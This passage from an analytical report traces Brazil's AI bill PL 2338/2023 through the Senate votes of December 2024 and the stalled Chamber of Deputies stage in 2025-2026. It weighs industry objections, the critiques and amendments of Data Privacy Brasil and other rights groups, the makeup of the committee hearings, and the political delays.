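Industry opposed the jurists' draft on grounds of cost, uncertainty and competition with richer countries. A company would have to pay for tests, records and an impact assessment even if its product never earned money. As Ramos had argued in 2023, the largest companies can most easily afford this. Sombra warned the committee that Brazilian startups and developers did not yet understand how much the bill could affect them.

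The draft's design also created uncertainty. A regulator could add a new high-risk use after a company had built its product, and several regulators might claim authority over the same system. Investors would have to price in duties that had not yet been defined. Mecias de Jesus proposed tighter limits on the regulators' discretion, and Gomes partly accepted the proposal by requiring regulators to give fuller reasons.

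Maranhão reported that supporters of PL 21/2020 expected the draft's detailed governance rules to hold back investment, while supporters of PL 2338/2023 thought vague principles would do so. Maranhão thought neither bill dealt with Brazil's real obstacles. Developing a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Brazil had to choose between building such models and only applying foreign ones. Maranhão wanted more flexible public procurement, money for computing capacity, and easier cooperation between universities and industry. Izalci Lucas similarly argued that a country with restrictive rules would end up depending on foreign technology.

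The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) had a chance to argue for lighter rules at a hearing on self-regulation and good practice on 4 September 2024. According to the official log of Pacheco's bill, the other speakers came from the trade group ITI, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, the Rio research institute ITS and a law practice, and none came from a union or consumer body.

Gomes rejected some of industry's requests. He refused to give business confederations seats in the SIA, the proposed system of regulators, because the SIA was meant to coordinate public bodies. He also kept the list of high-risk uses open, arguing that a closed list would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky uses were missing from it. By the time of the vote, Gomes counted CNI, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the banking federation Febraban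 among the text's supporters, though he said CNI's support came with recommendations.

Data Privacy Brasil answered the cost argument by saying that a risk-based law already limits the burden. Bioni and colleagues argued that most duties fall on high-risk uses, so harmless systems incur little of the cost. They responded to the complaint about uncertainty by pointing to the criteria for updating the list, from which companies can see what a regulator must consider. They also repeated Bioni's point about false trade-offs, adding that the real choice was between innovation that strengthens democracy and innovation that damages it.

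The reply is stronger on uncertainty than on cost. Published criteria are easier to plan around than a general principle that each judge may read differently. But a company that makes hiring software has a high-risk product however small the company is, and the argument about proportionality doesn't address how it would pay for an assessment. Maranhão's point about investment also still stands, since lighter or clearer duties would not by themselves provide computing capacity. Bioni had partly conceded this in his own study when he asked for a chapter on positive state policies.

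### Criticism from the digital rights groups

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, to which Data Privacy Brasil belongs, supported the bill from June 2023 but wanted it to go further. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), of the research group LAPIN, wrote the coalition's technical note that August. They praised the bill's provisions on rights and impact assessments, and listed facial recognition, public security, the choice of regulator and the excessive-risk category as issues that still needed work.

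They were especially worried about facial recognition because it makes more errors for some groups than for others. They cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial systems were more accurate for white men than for black people and women, and they pointed to wrongful arrests in Brazil. In October, Mendes told the committee that, by one researcher's count, 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were black. That figure alone does not show how often the systems were wrong, since it also depends on where the police use them and whom they are looking for. The Senate's text restricted live facial recognition in public but kept exceptions for the police.

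Azevedo and colleagues also wanted the law to presume that an individual facing an automated decision is the weaker party, as consumer law does. They proposed adding the protection of children, older people and people with disabilities to the bill's foundations. The final Article 5 partly addressed this by requiring systems intended for vulnerable groups to use clear language suited to people's age and understanding, and to serve those groups' best interests.

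ITS, the research institute, complained instead about the process. ITS Rio (2024) accepted that the public had taken part, but found little diversity among the participants. Senators relied on hearings and written notes, and gave no formal account of which suggestions they had accepted or why. Senator Chico Rodrigues later credited Gomes with more than 80 public hearings, but that number would not make up for the missing explanations. The committee was then holding only its 24th meeting, so the figure, if correct, must include other events.

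### The note of 3 December and the votes

Two days before the committee voted, Data Privacy Brasil published its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The organisation backed the text of 28 November, which in its view sought to balance innovation with fundamental rights and kept the risk-based approach. It regretted "setbacks" in workers' rights and in the constitution's promise of protection against automation.

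In most of the note, Data Privacy Brasil warned about amendments still to come. It accused traditional industry and the large platforms of trying to delete the copyright chapter, exempt early stages of development from assessment duties, and take the platforms' recommendation systems off the high-risk list. The copyright chapter stayed in the bill with adjustments, and Gomes rejected a broader exemption for research, but the platforms' systems came off the list. The organisation had therefore endorsed a more protective version than the one senators passed a week later.

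The note did not mention that the rights to explanation and human review had been narrowed, or that the preliminary assessment had become optional. Gomes's account suggests that both changes were already in the November text. The omission is notable because the organisation had praised the universal rights a year earlier and Bioni had told senators that principles needed procedures. The note was short and came on the eve of a vote, so it may have had to concentrate on what could still change, but it could have left readers thinking that workers were the only significant losers.

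There were still good reasons to accept the compromise. The text kept impact assessments, a coordinating regulator and enforceable rights for people affected by high-risk systems, none of which PL 21/2020 would have secured. Approval would also archive that older bill. Further delay would have given opponents more time to weaken the text, and Pacheco, its sponsor, was due to leave the Senate presidency in February 2025. The organisation did not give these reasons in its note, where it mentioned only balance and private pressure. The risk was that deputies would treat the compromise as the most protective version available and negotiate weaker protections.

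The committee approved Gomes's report on 5 December by a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without a roll call. Brasil de Fato, a news site, attributed this to an agreement between government and opposition, which Gomes had secured by removing disputed passages on information integrity. In the closing thanks, Gomes mentioned Mendes and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, but not Bioni or Data Privacy Brasil.

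Government senators said they would reopen the dispute in the full Senate, and the PT requested a separate vote on one amendment. The PL and the Progressistas, a conservative party, made similar requests. All three parties withdrew their requests on 10 December, and the Senate rejected every remaining floor amendment. That vote was symbolic too. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* named three opponents, Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Eduardo Girão. The official log of Pacheco's bill also lists Magno Malta. The Senate adopted the final wording the same day without another vote and sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025.

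## The bill in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 to 2026

The Chamber's special AI committee began work on 20 May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressistas, as rapporteur. Bioni testified on 10 June, at the first hearing with outside speakers, alongside Mendes, the former rapporteur of the jurists' commission. Data Privacy Brasil sent amendments to the committee's advisers in September and published a study of the hearings in October.

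### Who spoke at the hearings

In *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) asked which sectors the committee had heard and which subjects were new since the Senate stage. They followed all twelve hearings, summarised the speeches in spreadsheets and, from July, checked the summaries against the official minutes. They left out the first hearing, where deputies only settled their work plan, and sorted the speakers at the other eleven by the affiliation given on the Chamber's list.

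The private sector had the largest share (33.1%), followed by government (27.7%), civil society (21.6%) and the technical and scientific community (15%). These figures are averages of the percentages at each hearing, and they add up to only 97.4%. The 15% looks like an error, because the study's tables give about 17.6% for the technical and scientific community, which would bring the total to about 100%.

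Civil society had no speaker at four hearings. One was about national competitiveness, and two-thirds of its speakers came from business. Two were about infrastructure, incentives and regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision). The other was the second of two hearings on AI in public services and critical infrastructure. Civil society's absence from that hearing is the hardest to defend, because people who depend on a public service usually cannot switch to another provider.

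The study probably understates the presence of business. Its method counts associations made up only of companies as private, yet its tables list Pró-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, and the book publishers' union SNEL under civil society. The speaker from Conexis, the telecoms operators' association, appears as private in one list and as civil society in another. Counting all three as private would raise the private sector's share to about 38% and cut civil society's to about 17%. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that this classification is ambiguous, and note that a speaker may also have ties to another sector.

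Their employer was also taking part in the process they were studying, and Bioni is one of the civil-society speakers they counted. The study says repeatedly that it does not express the organisation's position, but in its conclusion Data Privacy Brasil "reiterates" that Brazil's model should follow the constitution's principles of dignity and equality. It also asserts that well-designed regulation shows no sign of harming innovation, although some speakers had told deputies that the bill would add costs and keep new developers out of the market. The speaker counts are more reliable than these conclusions because anyone can check them against the Chamber's lists, but they do not show whose arguments Ribeiro accepted.

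The researchers compared the speeches with the Senate's final report to find new themes. They highlighted AI policies made by individual states (Piauí presented its own model), computing infrastructure that startups could share, and digital bioethics committees like those that review medical research. Other speakers wanted proof of clinical efficacy before hospitals use an AI system, or separate rules for general-purpose models (the "engine") and the products built with them (the "car"). Some of these themes were not entirely new. Maranhão, for example, had asked senators for investment in computing capacity in 2023.

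Speakers also disagreed about who should coordinate AI regulation. Some feared the job would overload the ANPD and preferred a new agency, while others thought using existing agencies would be cheaper and legally safer.

### The September amendments

Data Privacy Brasil gave a reason for each amendment, followed by the Senate's wording and its own. It worked with IDP, where Bioni teaches, to write the parts on data sharing.

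The organisation proposed an amendment giving people the right, at every level of risk, to refuse the use of their personal data to build datasets and train AI. It argued that X, LinkedIn and Meta had started training on their users' data by default, relying on the LGPD's "legitimate interest" ground. The LGPD already lets people object to unlawful uses of their data, and the new right would cover lawful uses too. But a developer that collects text from the open web often cannot tell whose data it holds, and removing one person's data from a finished model may require retraining it. The amendment addresses neither problem and sets no deadline or procedure. The right would work best against platforms that train on their own users' data, because they know who their users are and can ask them before training begins.

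The Senate's text already bans systems built to induce behaviour that harms people's health, safety or rights. A chatbot designed only to keep people talking is not built for that purpose, so Data Privacy Brasil proposed a broader right not to suffer abusive manipulation that damages autonomy. Its proposal would also require developers to limit human-like design. It argued that chatbots flatter users because companies design them to please, and that their human-like manner makes people feel they are dealing with a person. It also warned that heavy use could push some people, especially those with certain mental health conditions, towards paranoia.

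Data Privacy Brasil supports these claims with research papers and press articles, but gives no estimate of how common the worst harms are. It also does not define "abusive", so a company could not easily tell when a friendly tutor becomes a manipulative companion. Brazilian judges already interpret the word in consumer law on advertising, but developers would have to wait years for enough rulings to guide them.

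A related amendment would require labels on commercial content that AI has generated or altered. Its justification is mostly about disinformation and democratic institutions, which a rule about advertising would barely affect.

People affected by a high-risk system would gain the right to take part in its preliminary and impact assessments, alone or through representative organisations. Companies would have to invite vulnerable groups and consider their objections. Only the ANPD, working with the sectoral authorities, could simplify or waive public participation. Data Privacy Brasil cites a 2025 study by the law scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, who argue that affected people should have rights in the process.

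The amendment does not settle who may speak for a group such as older patients. A company could choose a friendly association, or hold meetings that delay a product without improving it. Groups like Data Privacy Brasil would also gain a formal role in companies' assessments, and the document does not discuss this interest.

Under Article 12, a company "may" make a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before releasing it. Data Privacy Brasil wanted to change "may" to "must". It presented the change as a saving, because companies would learn early whether they needed a full impact assessment.

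Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and regards it as queue-management software. Under the Senate's text, the company can skip assessing the tool's risk level and never notice that it probably counts as a high-risk health use. The high-risk duties still apply, but perhaps nobody looks into them until the tool has sent a patient with a heart attack to the back of the queue. If the assessment were compulsory, the company would have to compare the tool's purpose with the high-risk list before selling it. If it matched, the company would carry out an impact assessment, test whether the tool ranks some groups of patients too low, and share the results with the health regulator. Patients would have the same rights to explanation and human review in both cases, since these rights depend on how the tool is used.

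Gomes had made the check optional out of respect for economic freedom, and a compulsory one would also cover spam filters and video games. Checking those should take little work, since the company would mostly be comparing a purpose with a list. A company that misunderstands its own product might not classify it correctly on a form, but the regulator would have a record to question.

Data Privacy Brasil argued for a minimum method for impact assessments, with four stages: preparation, identifying risks, mitigating them, and monitoring. It said that without one, companies would have to wait for each sectoral authority to publish a method, and could be punished for choosing the wrong one in good faith.

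The proposal closely follows Article 24 of the jurists' draft, which the Senate had cut back. Apparently through a small copying error, the list of things to record jumps from item c to item e and omits the severity of possible harm, which the jurists had included. Another article describes a "simplified procedure" without specifying who may use it, so as written both procedures would apply to everyone. Deputies could easily fix these faults. A more basic objection is that Congress would have to amend the law whenever the method became outdated, and that a startup would have to follow the same full method as a bank.

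The ANPD would have to publish general rules before sectoral authorities could regulate impact assessments. It could also revise their high-risk classifications and would have priority in opening investigations, and its interpretation of the law would be final at the administrative level. Cade, the competition authority, would join the SIA. The organisation wanted to prevent regulators from issuing contradictory rules that companies could not follow.

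If the ANPD were late, the health and telecoms regulators would have to wait, however well they knew their fields. The organisation had criticised this kind of waiting when it argued for putting a method in the law itself, though that method would give companies something to follow in the meantime. Its draft also keeps a phrase in Article 16 that gives sectoral authorities precedence on technical matters, which is hard to reconcile with the ANPD's new power to overrule them.

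The bill exempts systems used only for national defence. Data Privacy Brasil would keep the exemption but require respect for due process and the law's principles, as the LGPD does. The armed forces could object that lawsuits over general principles might expose secret systems. Critics of the exemption could say the change is weak because it adds no assessment or supervisor. Bioni himself had told senators that principles need procedures to be usable.

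**Public security.** Here Data Privacy Brasil proposed much firmer controls:

- a public register of every AI system the police use, with its supplier, purpose, legal basis and past incidents
- an independent opinion on the risk of discrimination before a system is used
- regular access to data and automated decisions for public defenders and prosecutors
- an annual report to Congress, with figures by race, gender, region and class
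- full compensation for people whose rights the police violate, and an immediate internal investigation
- no links between police systems and health, education, welfare or civil biometric databases, unless a specific law allows them

Police forces could object that a detailed register would help criminals avoid detection and that outside reviews would slow urgent work. The register could leave out operational details, but the amendment has no exception for them. Civil society organisations could be among the accredited reviewers, which could give groups like Data Privacy Brasil another role. The proposals do not include a complete ban on live facial recognition.

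**Data governance.** The organisation proposed definitions and duties meant to help public bodies, companies and researchers share data securely. Under the proposal, sectoral authorities could set up shared "data ecosystems" in fields such as health and education. But the organisation also says in the document that data governance and interoperability need their own laws, which is a good argument for keeping most of this out of a bill that already covers many subjects.

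A more specific article would give the public access to environmental, urban and social information about data centres and stop operators from using trade secrecy to withhold energy and water figures. The organisation argued that cities and states compete for these projects with tax breaks without considering the damage. Companies might object that detailed energy figures reveal their capacity to competitors. Publishing the figures after a delay or in aggregate could partly address that concern.

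The Senate had removed explanation and human review outside high-risk uses, as well as strict liability for high-risk systems. The organisation did not ask deputies to restore any of these, and did not explain why in the document. It may have thought that reopening the Senate's main compromises would endanger the rest.

### Delays and rival bills

Rodrigues and colleagues expected the committee's final report in December 2025. That month the government sent Congress a separate bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025. The Senate's text only authorises the executive to establish the SIA, because under the constitution only the president can propose laws that create federal bodies. A bill from the president avoids a challenge on that ground, but it gives deputies a second text to coordinate with the first.

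Ribeiro did not deliver his report on 19 or 27 May 2026, the two dates given for it. In June Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This was sensible because the Senate will have the last word, but it also meant that disagreement in either house could delay the bill.

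Ribeiro asked for priority for a bill to encourage investment in data centres, but refused to add its contested incentives to the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). His refusal may also leave little room for the organisation's article on data centres.

By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. In *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), Startupi wrote that companies faced a regulatory vacuum but still had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for that year's campaign.

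The ANPD has meanwhile started a regulatory sandbox for AI companies, a type of trial scheme that the bill provides for. The agency can use its existing powers over personal data, but it cannot impose the bill's duties on high-risk systems. In its September proposals, Data Privacy Brasil had accepted sandboxes as long as regulators justified any relaxation of the rules and did not encourage riskier activities.

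In 2026 the organisation pursued some of its aims through texts other than the AI bill. For example, its June proposal for a national data protection policy includes an article on police and intelligence data that overlaps with its public security amendments and does not depend on the bill.

Deputies were also advancing narrower bills. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a consumer rights bill that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, 2026, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*). It could restore some of the protection that the Senate had limited to high-risk systems. The same committee approved PL 6706/2025, which would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, a less specific measure than a right to refuse training (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por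 inteligência artificial*). Neither approval was a vote of the full Chamber.

On 1 October the AI bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Copyright remained one of the difficult subjects. At the hearings, cultural groups and publishers wanted payment when developers train on their works. Most technology companies preferred an electronic opt-out for owners, with any payment tied to commercial output. In November the bill still included a requirement that developers pay rights holders, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

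In a column of 23 November, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) described the AI bill as stalled. He blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large platforms for delaying both the AI bill and the digital markets bill. His main example, a video in which the deputy Nikolas Ferreira celebrated a postponement, concerned the markets bill. Ribeiro's unfinished report and the lack of an agreement with the Senate explain the AI bill's delay at least as well.

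The group could not stop the markets bill for long. By 3 December the Chamber had passed it and it was on its way to the Senate (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). Motta stressed that the bill expressly prohibits interference with content moderation or freedom of expression (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

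The AI bill had not reached a floor vote by early December. It will not lapse when the newly elected Congress takes office in February 2027, but the Chamber's temporary committees end with the legislature. If Ribeiro's committee does not vote before then, the next Chamber will have to decide who examines the bill.
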